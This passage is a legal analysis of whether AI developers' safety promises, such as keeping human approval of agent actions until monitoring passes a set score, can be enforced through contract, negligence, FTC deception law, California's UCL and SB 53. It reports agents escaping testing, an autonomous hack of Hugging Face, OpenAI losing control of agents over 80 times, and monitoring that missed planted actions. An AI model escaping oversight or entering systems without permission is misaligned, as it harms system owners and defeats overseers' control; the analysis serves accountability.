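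A business customer could meet this test. Suppose a software firm's head of security reads the invented promise and, because of it, cancels an order for a tool that would have blocked the agent's unapproved connections. The company then secretly lifts the rule, an agent posts the firm's files on a public server, and the firm spends $200,000 on the clean-up. The firm changed its behaviour because of the promise and lost money as a result. An ordinary user who would have subscribed anyway did not change their behaviour because of the promise, and neither did a member of the public who merely felt reassured.

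The company would argue that no sensible business relies on a web page that can change next week. That argument would be strong if the company had openly lowered the threshold to 85, but it is weak here because the company left the old promise on its website after lifting the rule. Even a customer who checked the page every morning would have kept believing that a person approved each action.

English courts would probably reject the software firm's claim if it rested on estoppel alone. Promissory estoppel mainly stops someone from going back on a promise not to enforce existing rights, and the Court of Appeal held in *Combe v Combe* (1951) that it does not create a new cause of action. The firm would need to prove a contract or a false statement instead. English contract law is less strict about loss, though, since a claimant who proves a breach but no financial harm can still win a nominal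 sum.

### When a published assurance could bind

Some lawyers think the Northwest courts asked the wrong question. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was irrelevant whether passengers had read the policy. In comments carried by Out-Law News, he argued that people run into fine print every day and "we should focus on what Northwest said it would do". The Register (2004) warned that the ruling could undermine established law on the enforceability of website terms, though it granted that the reasoning had "some intellectual merit". This is unfair, since companies regularly hold customers to terms that nobody reads. The comparison isn't exact, though, because customers often have to click to accept those terms, which they don't do for a safety policy.

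Not every court has followed Northwest. JetBlue, another US airline, also gave passenger data to an outside company despite its privacy policy. *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?* (Goldman, 2005) notes that the court assumed the policy was a valid contract, even though customers reached it through an optional link and none claimed to have read it. The claim still failed because the passengers could not show an economic loss. So a plaintiff who overcomes the problem of acceptance may still lose on damages.

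Security Boulevard's *Court Rules Airline Not Bound By Privacy Policy* (2019) distinguishes aspirations, such as "We treat customers like family", from contracts, such as a shop's policy of accepting returns of unopened goods with a receipt for seven days. The article argues that Delta's promise to protect data was a contract despite the disclaimer. The invented commitment also looks more like the returns policy, since it has a number, a procedure and someone to judge the result.

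A customer who wanted to enforce it would have the best chance on these facts:

- The company repeated the commitment in a signed contract, an order form or a written answer to the customer's security questions.
- It did not disclaim a contract, and it had agreed to give notice before changing the threshold.
- The customer read the commitment before buying and can prove it, for example with an email.
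- Because of it, the customer paid more, gave the agent wider access or dropped a safeguard of its own.
- An agent acting without approval caused a loss that the customer can put a figure on.

The signed contract matters most, because a customer whose contract includes the commitment does not have to prove that a web page was an offer and can argue directly about the breach and the loss. Large businesses can sometimes negotiate for such a term, but an individual subscriber usually has to accept the company's standard form.

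### Negligence in a voluntary undertaking

A person whom an agent injures may have a claim without ever having read the promise. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a companion summary covering civil wrongs, deals with someone who takes on a service for another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it. If carelessness in that service causes physical harm, the third person can sue in any of three situations:

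- The carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the other party, or the injured person, relied on the service.

California's courts recognise this kind of claim. After a tractor ran over a 19-year-old dairy worker, his parents sued a safety consultant that the dairy had hired. The consultant was not his employer and had no contract with him, but in 2018 an appeal court there revived the lawsuit, holding that a jury could decide whether the consultant owed him a duty and had breached it.

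Reliance is probably the most useful of the three grounds against the invented company. Suppose a software firm trusts the promise and switches off its own controls on what the agents do online. An agent then gets into a hospital's network and disables an alarm, and a patient is hurt. The patient has no contract and didn't rely on the promise, but can cite the firm's reliance, so a voluntary undertaking is the strongest of these routes for someone physically harmed by the broken promise.

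A plaintiff could also claim that the broken commitment increased the risk of harm, but success depends on what the court compares that risk with. Some courts ask whether the plaintiff was in more danger than if the defendant had never taken on the task. The company could then argue that its agents would have been just as dangerous if they had always run without approval.

The invented company might also deny that it undertook anything. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there was to be no alcohol at a party at their home. Guests allegedly drank anyway, and the mother of a boy who died sued the hosts. The court found no voluntary undertaking, because the parents had stated an intention but done nothing to carry it out. A syllabus on the Kansas Courts website describes a similar threshold, which requires a defendant to take affirmative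 action to assume an obligation, or to intend to provide a service for someone else's benefit. A developer that publishes a safeguard and never builds it could therefore be better protected against this claim than one that builds it and later removes it. The company did operate the approval rule for a time, which helps the patient. But it could reply that it was only managing its own product.

The patient would also have to show that a human reviewer would probably have stopped the agent. That could be hard, because reviewers who approve action after action do not always look closely. Section 324A covers physical harm to people or their property, so if the hospital lost only money or confidential data, it would probably need a different claim.

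An outside evaluator could also be sued, though courts may be reluctant to hold it liable. Midpage's *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011) summarises a case about an engineering firm that tested emissions at a beryllium plant in Pennsylvania in 1971 and 1982. The firm found that the emissions exceeded federal limits and told the plant's owners, but not the government or the neighbours. When a resident with a lung disease sued the firm under section 324A, the trial court ruled for the firm. An evaluator that measured the 88 and told only the company could make a similar defence.

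Lawsuits over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise the related question of whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. The shooter, who had used ChatGPT, killed eight people in February 2026. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that an OpenAI team reviewed the conversations months earlier, judged them a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled it. If that is right, OpenAI had done more than announce an intention, because its staff had already carried out the review that the plaintiffs say should have led to a warning. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the cases. On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow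 redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). That order concerned secrecy and did not settle whether OpenAI owed a duty.

### Standing in federal court

U.S. federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have a personal stake in the dispute. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably redress. Members of the conservation group said they hoped to travel abroad again some day to see endangered animals. The Court held that such a vague plan did not show an injury, however much they cared about the animals. Someone who cares a great deal about AI safety would face the same difficulty.

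The Court was also strict about future harm in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls, and some had spent money to avoid this. The Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", although it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a substantial risk. It also held that the spending did not give them standing, because people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a speculative danger. A business that bought extra security after hearing about the 88 might be denied standing under this rule if no attack looked likely.

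*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) treats lawsuits for money differently from lawsuits to prevent harm. A credit reporting agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people claim damages. The other 6,332 had the same error in their files, but the agency had not passed it on. The Court held that the risk of it doing so later was not enough on its own to entitle them to damages. It compared them to someone who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and is never hit. The Court said a person at risk may still seek an order to prevent harm that is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

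If the invented company ran its agents without approval for a month and nothing went wrong, everyone with a computer online would be in the same position as that driver. Nobody could claim damages in federal court for the danger alone. A court could in principle order the company to restore the approval rule, but each plaintiff would have to show a substantial risk to themselves.

Some made-up figures show how hard that is. Suppose that the agents attempt 1,000 unauthorised actions a year, spread evenly over a million outside systems, and that the monitoring misses 12% of them. The expected number of missed actions against any one system is then

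$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.12}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00012$$

a year, or about one in 8,300. Around 120 actions would still get through somewhere. Harm to somebody is then almost certain, but no single owner could easily persuade a judge that the risk to their own system was imminent and substantial. An owner whom the agents had already attacked would have a better argument, since a second attack on the same target is easier to believe in.

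Congress could create a new right to sue, but it could not remove the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court has suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court imagined a federal law that let anyone sue a polluting factory. A neighbour whose land was damaged could sue in federal court, but a person in Hawaii whom the pollution never touched could not, even if Congress had promised both of them a fixed payment. A federal law that let every citizen sue over a broken AI safety policy would face the same limit.

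### State courts and England

Each state decides who may sue in its courts, and some let more people sue than the federal courts do. This partly explains why advocacy groups have brought AI cases in California's state courts. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. It wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

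That account of harm would probably fail in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to campaign against a defendant's actions. LASST relies instead on California's anti-hacking law and its Unfair Competition Law, which has its own test for private plaintiffs. LASST has not sued for breach of a safety policy, so a win would not establish that such policies bind anyone. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in November other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three more developers in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI.

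English courts have no separate constitutional test of injury for ordinary private claims. A customer whose contract included the commitment could therefore sue as soon as the company lifted the rule, and could ask for an order to restore it. Someone without such a contract would gain little from the absence of that test. An English court can sometimes forbid a wrong before it happens, but only if the act would wrong the person asking and the danger is imminent.

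### How each possible plaintiff would fare

The table applies these rules to the invented breach. Except where noted, the promise appeared only on the company's website.

| Person | Before any harm | After an unapproved agent causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | No claim | May sue for their own loss, perhaps only in arbitration. Suing on the promise requires proof that they read it and relied on it |
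| Business customer | No claim, unless its contract includes the promise | Has the best chance of enforcing the promise itself, if it is in the contract or the customer can prove reliance and loss |
| Employee | No claim, since the company promised them nothing | Only for a separate wrong, such as punishment for reporting the breach |
| Shareholder | No claim on the promise; company and securities law have their own rules | The same |
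| Evaluator | Only if its own contract bars the company from lifting the rule without its confirmation | The same, and people who were hurt might sue it |
| Owner of a system that an agent breaks into | No claim, unless an attack on that system is imminent | Yes for the hack, no for the broken condition |
| Advocacy group | Not in federal court; in a state court, it depends on the statute | The same |
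| Attorney general | No private-law claim; may sue under statutes that protect the public | The same |

The attorney general is already using the office's powers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

Private law therefore gives almost nobody a claim before harm occurs, which is when an order to restore the approval rule would do the most good. The clearest plaintiff is the owner of a system that has already been hacked. That owner could sue under computer intrusion laws or for negligence, and would have much the same case if the company had never promised anything. The promise might help as evidence, because it shows that the company had identified human approval as a sensible precaution, and the test report shows that the company knew its monitoring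 missed 12 of the 100 planted actions.

Winning would not enforce the promise, however. A court would normally award the cost of the damage and might forbid further intrusions, but it would have no particular reason to require a score of 95 or an outside evaluator. The company could pay for the clean-up and still leave the approval rule off. Not every owner will want to sue, either. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to resolve the July breach and is not a party to LASST's lawsuit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

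## Can a broken safety promise be punished as deception?

The passengers who sued Northwest Airlines over its privacy policy lost because they could not show a contract or a financial loss. A government agency that accuses a company of deceiving consumers does not have to show either. It has to show that the company made a misleading statement, and the broken promise is evidence that the statement misled people. The agency therefore doesn't need to find someone to whom the company owed the promise. But most decisions about suing are left to public officials, who may decline to act, as the U.S. Department of Transportation did over Northwest.

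### The federal test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the policy statement on deception that it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The company makes a representation, leaves something out or follows some other practice that conveys a message.
- The message is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
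- The message is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that a particular customer read the statement and lost money.

The invented company's published promise probably meets all three conditions. It is a plain statement about how the coding agents work. A reasonable customer who read it after the company lifted the rule would think a person still approved each online action, and might therefore give the agent access to the firm's passwords. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material.

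The promise may have been honest when the company wrote it. Suppose the company published it in January and lifted the rule in June, with a score of 88. The page was accurate until June, then became misleading because the company left it up after lifting the rule. The company could have avoided most of the deception by telling customers about the change that day, since deception law doesn't require a score of 95. Customers who had bought the agent because of the old text might still complain if the notice was hard to find. But a company that clearly announces it is loosening its safeguards has usually not deceived anyone.

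The FTC regularly brings cases over broken assurances in other industries. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (November 9 – 13, 2026)* describes the FTC's lawsuit against the telehealth company Hims and Hers, which allegedly shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others after assuring customers that it protected their privacy. Utah and California sued alongside the FTC in July 2026, and five more states joined in November.

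### The 2023 argument about voluntary AI commitments

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could already enforce them, though many people called them voluntary and therefore unenforceable.

Senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed the commitments, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether it made the promise in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech. The article's main precedents are the numerous cases the FTC had brought against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two sets of rules for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Companies did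 not have to join either programme, but those that said they complied had to be telling the truth.

The article conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the White House commitments "wiggle room". But it argued that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, who does not read it as a contracts lawyer would. It also identified commitments definite enough to enforce immediately, such as the promise to test models internally and externally for listed risks.

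The argument is sound for promises of that kind. The Safe Harbor cases are a weaker guide to other promises, because an official can check a list to see whether a company belongs to a certification programme but has no such list for a claim like "We prioritise safety research". According to the article, most of the FTC's privacy cases also ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested how far the agency can take this reasoning.

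Leading AI developers signed a set of commitments at the White House in September 2026. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, published on 2 October, Zweifel-Keegan makes the same argument about these commitments, that the FTC can act if the companies fail to deliver the governance and accountability measures they promised. If he is right, a company that advertises having signed the agreement could face legal consequences for breaking it, even though the agreement itself has no penalties.

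### Where the FTC's inquiry stands

The FTC is investigating AI developers, though it has not accused any of them of breaking the law. It disclosed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it began in the summer. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it can use before deciding whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

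The request for marketing materials matters for autonomy commitments because, to bring a deception case, the FTC would need to compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its incident records show. The demands don't show whether the FTC plans such a case, since the same documents would also help it argue that the companies' conduct was unfair regardless of what they had said.

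On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them. As of 4 November the agency had not announced any action against either company or given a date for the testimony, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator both companies had used to analyse incidents.

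The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was until recently wary of such cases. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the agency settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC had not shown the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires, and under his leadership the agency later cancelled the settlement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson's tone changed after the attack on Hugging Face, and he now insists that companies answer for what their agents do. A broken autonomy commitment would also be an easier case for him than Rytr, because the invented company made the misleading statement itself, while the complaint against Rytr rested on what customers might do with its tool.

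### California's Unfair Competition Law

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a user or an advocacy group cannot sue under it. States have their own consumer-protection laws. The most important for AI developers is California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because many developers are headquartered there. The UCL prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

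| Prong | What the plaintiff must show | Possible use against the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | The practice is likely to deceive members of the public | The promise stayed on the website after the company lifted the rule |
| Unlawful | The practice breaks another law | An agent entered someone's computer system without permission |
| Unfair | Courts use several tests. Some weigh the harm against the company's reasons; others require a link to a policy in existing law | The company released agents onto the internet although it knew that its monitoring missed 12 of 100 planted actions |

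Despite its name, the fraudulent prong does not require an intention to deceive. It is the only one of the three prongs that depends on what the company said. Breaking a voluntary policy is not unlawful in itself, although SB 53, California's statute on frontier developers, requires companies to follow some of their own policies.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over cyberattacks by the company's agents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the lawsuit as the first by a state specifically over those attacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, with claims under the UCL and for public nuisance.

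The first claim comes close to treating a broken safety promise as deception. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment.

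California uses the alleged breach of OpenAI's internal policies to show that the company's public statements were misleading. This doesn't mean that breaking an internal policy is itself illegal. If OpenAI had kept the same policies but said nothing publicly about its testing, the breach would not prove deception, though it might still help to show that the company knew about the danger.

Some of the alleged assurances are much easier to test than others. "Constant oversight" is close to a factual claim, and a night when nobody was watching the agents could disprove it. "Robust monitoring" leaves more room for argument. OpenAI could say that its monitoring was robust by industry standards and that the agents defeated it anyway. Records of what its staff knew would then matter a great deal, because a company that has seen its safeguards fail has less excuse for calling them robust.

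OpenAI might also dispute whether the statements were material. A customer choosing a chatbot may not care how its developer isolates unreleased models. Materiality is easier to show for the invented promise, which describes the product customers use.

The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that under California law a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The claim could succeed even if a judge found all of OpenAI's assurances too vague to mislead anybody.

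Before California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, his office subpoenaed the company, using a power to demand evidence before suing that almost no private plaintiff has. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and otherwise sent mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the state still lacked complete records when it sued, despite the subpoena.

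The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction could matter more than the money. On the deception claim alone, a judge might only order OpenAI to stop making misleading statements, and OpenAI could comply by promising less. The nuisance claim would give the judge a firmer basis for ordering changes to the testing itself.

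OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The comparison with other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that its practices were not unfair, but it would not affect whether OpenAI's statements were false.

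The complaint's allegations have not been proved, and International Business Times UK noted that no court had ruled on either claim. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no later filing when Bonta described the case in his newsletter on 22 November.

Other states' lawsuits have less to do with how OpenAI develops its models. Florida was the first state to sue the company, on 1 June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI and its chief executive of ignoring internal and external safety warnings and hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public. The warnings bear on the decision to release a model, but the claims concern harm to users. Eight other states sued on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about how safe the chatbot was. If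 those states win, the ruling would confirm that a state can punish false assurances about an AI product, but it would not settle anything about tests inside a laboratory.

### Who else can use the UCL

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public, even if they had lost nothing. California's voters then changed section 17204 to require that a private plaintiff have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The attorney general does not have to meet this test.

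A subscriber can sometimes show easily that they lost money. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers complained that a company had falsely labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that people who would not have bought them without the label had lost money. A user could make the same argument if they subscribed to the invented company's agent because of the promise of human approval, after the company had secretly lifted the rule. They would not have to wait for an agent to cause damage, as they generally would in a negligence claim. But they would have to prove that they relied on the promise, and they could win only an injunction or some of their money back. An arbitration clause might also keep the claim out of court.

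Advocacy groups rarely buy the product because of the promise, so they need to show another kind of loss. The California Supreme Court recognised one in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that allegedly punished doctors for referring patients outside the insurer's network. It estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members about it. The court held that this could count as lost money or property. An organisation can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, but resources spent preparing the lawsuit don't count.

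Four nonprofits that sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 may rely on this ruling, because diverted resources would probably not give them standing in federal court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as fellow plaintiffs, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants.

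The four groups will need to show how much they spent and on what. Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since 1971 and could say that loss-of-control incidents took staff away from other work. The developers may argue that a group founded to campaign about AI diverts nothing by doing so. The 2023 ruling doesn't clearly resolve that objection. The court let the doctors' association sue even though doctors expect it to oppose insurers, but Aetna's policy directly affected the association's own members, while the nonprofits object to risks that a whole industry creates for everybody.

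In the lawsuit, the nonprofits argue mainly that developing frontier AI is unfair and a nuisance, not that companies broke their promises. The opening pages cite the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". A plaintiff in a deception case argues that the company's statements were false or misleading, but the nonprofits mostly argue that these warnings are true and that nobody who believes them should be building the technology. A court could grant everything they ask for without deciding whether any developer had kept its safety policy, or dismiss their case without weakening a more ordinary claim about a specific false promise.

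### Vague promises and opinions

Deception law works best on statements that evidence can contradict. The vaguer version of the invented promise was to keep human approval "as appropriate until monitoring is sufficiently effective". The FTC could argue that this gave an overall impression of agents under close human supervision, which might be enough if nobody approved anything. But if the company had its monitoring tested, discussed the 88 and decided that this was sufficient, the FTC would be attacking the company's judgement and would find it hard to show that the wording misled anyone.

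Opinions and general statements of purpose are harder still to challenge. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that lists building AI "in service of humanity" as the company's first commitment. No test result could show that to be false. A statement such as "We believe our monitoring is strong enough to replace human approval" is easier to challenge because it implies that the company has a basis for the belief. If its engineers had told the executives the opposite, the statement could mislead customers even though it begins with "we believe".

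### Free speech

A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects its safety policy as a contribution to public debate. Nike made a similar argument after Marc Kasky, a California activist, accused it of lying about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike had answered its critics in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these statements could be commercial speech, which has no constitutional protection if false or misleading. The majority considered who was speaking, whether the intended audience included customers, and whether the company was describing facts about its own business.

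The invented promise fits that description well because the company sells the agent, customers read the page, and the promise concerns how the company operates its product. Altman and Pachocki also argue in their essay that AI will be safer if power over it is widely distributed. That is an opinion on a public question, and a court would probably protect it even if most experts disagreed.

*Kasky* is a useful precedent with two weaknesses. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question, and the parties settled, so developers could ask the Court to take up the issue again. Kasky also sued on behalf of the public without claiming any loss of his own, which section 17204 no longer allows.

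### Whether the penalties are large enough

A penalty of $2,500 sounds trivial beside the sums in the AI industry. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents that OpenAI reported, the penalties against two defendants would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000.$$

The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

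The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation, which the UCL leaves to the courts. Suppose 50,000 people subscribed to the invented agent in the month after the company secretly lifted its approval rule. The maximum penalty would be $2,500 if the misleading web page counted as one violation, or $125 million if each new subscriber did. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. Victims are harder to count when the statement concerned tests inside a laboratory, because most people who saw it may not have bought anything as a result.

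The FTC has the opposite problem, since it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court also barred it from using its main route to recover consumers' money in federal court. The FTC has more power after a settlement, because a company that settles normally accepts an order, and breaking that order carries fines. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating it. An order against the invented company could make its promise binding by requiring human approval until an outside assessor confirmed a score of 95, but only after the company had already broken the promise once.

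### The invented commitment, published and kept internal

If the company published its promise, secretly lifted the rule at 88 and left the page up, the attorney general would have a strong claim under the fraudulent prong. The promise is so definite that the company could not plausibly say it had read it differently. The FTC could bring much the same case. Neither would need to find an injured user, but both would need the test report, and a subpoena would help only if someone gave them a reason to look. Investors who had read the promise might also have claims under securities law.

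Now suppose that the same sentence appeared only in an internal engineering manual. No customer read it, so it misled nobody, and lifting the rule would not by itself be deceptive. But if the company also told the public that "a person stays in control of everything our agents do online", that statement would be the deception. The manual would show what the company thought control required, and the test report would show that it knew it had fallen short. California uses OpenAI's internal policies in this way.

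If the company said nothing in public about supervision, a deception claim would probably fail. The FTC considered a similar silence in its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, where a manufacturer knew its tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver but did not warn farmers adequately. The FTC held that this was unfair but not deceptive, because silence about a risk is not always misleading. An unfairness claim requires actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A regulator with only the internal manual would therefore have to prove that agents running without approval were dangerous, and could use the broken rule mainly as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

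## What changes when a law tells developers to follow their own policies?

Regulatory incorporation makes a company's own written policy legally binding, so an enforcer has to prove only what the policy required and that the company didn't comply. The enforcer doesn't have to show that the company described its safeguards to the public, as a deception claim requires, or that the agents were dangerous, as an unfairness claim requires. California became the first US state to do this for frontier AI when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

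California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety policy and follow it, but lets them decide most of what the policy says. A State Senate press release from Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", which is partly right.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These companies have used, or intend to use, more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents, but they do not have to write a framework and are not subject to the penalties.

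A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Several of them bear directly on autonomy:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies
- its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
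- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- its internal governance for making sure that staff carry out the framework
- the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The statute sets no minimum score on any of these subjects and does not require human approval of an agent's actions. A company can describe its approach to outside testing by promising only to "consider" it.

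The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last two concern autonomy. Loss of control therefore counts only when it could lead to harm on that scale.

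Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the statute sets no standard for the justification. The law also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

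Only the attorney general may sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and no exception for good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature also dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally, according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

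### The invented promise under SB 53

Suppose the invented company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and the framework the law requires includes its promise to keep human approval until an outside evaluator confirms a score of 95. If the company lifts the rule at a score of 88, it violates the law by failing to comply with its own framework, even if nobody was harmed or misled. The company might argue that the approval rule concerned ordinary product quality, not catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to maintain because it chose to put the rule in a document on managing catastrophic risk.

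The attorney general could probably allege a second violation, because the old text stayed online and misled readers about whether the company was following it. The good-faith exception would not help a company that knew it was not following the text.

The 30-day rule gives the company a more promising defence. A material change can apparently take effect before the public hears about it, so the company might claim that it lowered the threshold to 85 on the day it lifted its own rule. It would need some proof of the change, since SB 53 defines a framework as *documented* protocols. And once 30 days had passed without publication, it would have broken the 30-day rule instead.

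SB 53 also requires a large developer to disclose some information when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must summarise its risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. An honest summary might reveal that no evaluator had confirmed the monitoring. But the company changed a permission setting, not the model, so it may not have had to publish anything. Developers can give an existing model more autonomy at any time, so disclosure tied to new models doesn't come when it would be most useful.

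If the company had instead put the same promise in a separate voluntary policy, lifting the rule would not violate the duty to comply, because the promise would not be in the framework. But SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If the approval rule was a safeguard against that kind of risk, leaving the promise online after lifting the rule could violate this prohibition. The attorney general would have to prove the link to catastrophic risk, which is harder than comparing 88 with 95.

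| Where the company wrote the promise | Lifting the rule at 88 | Leaving the old text in place |
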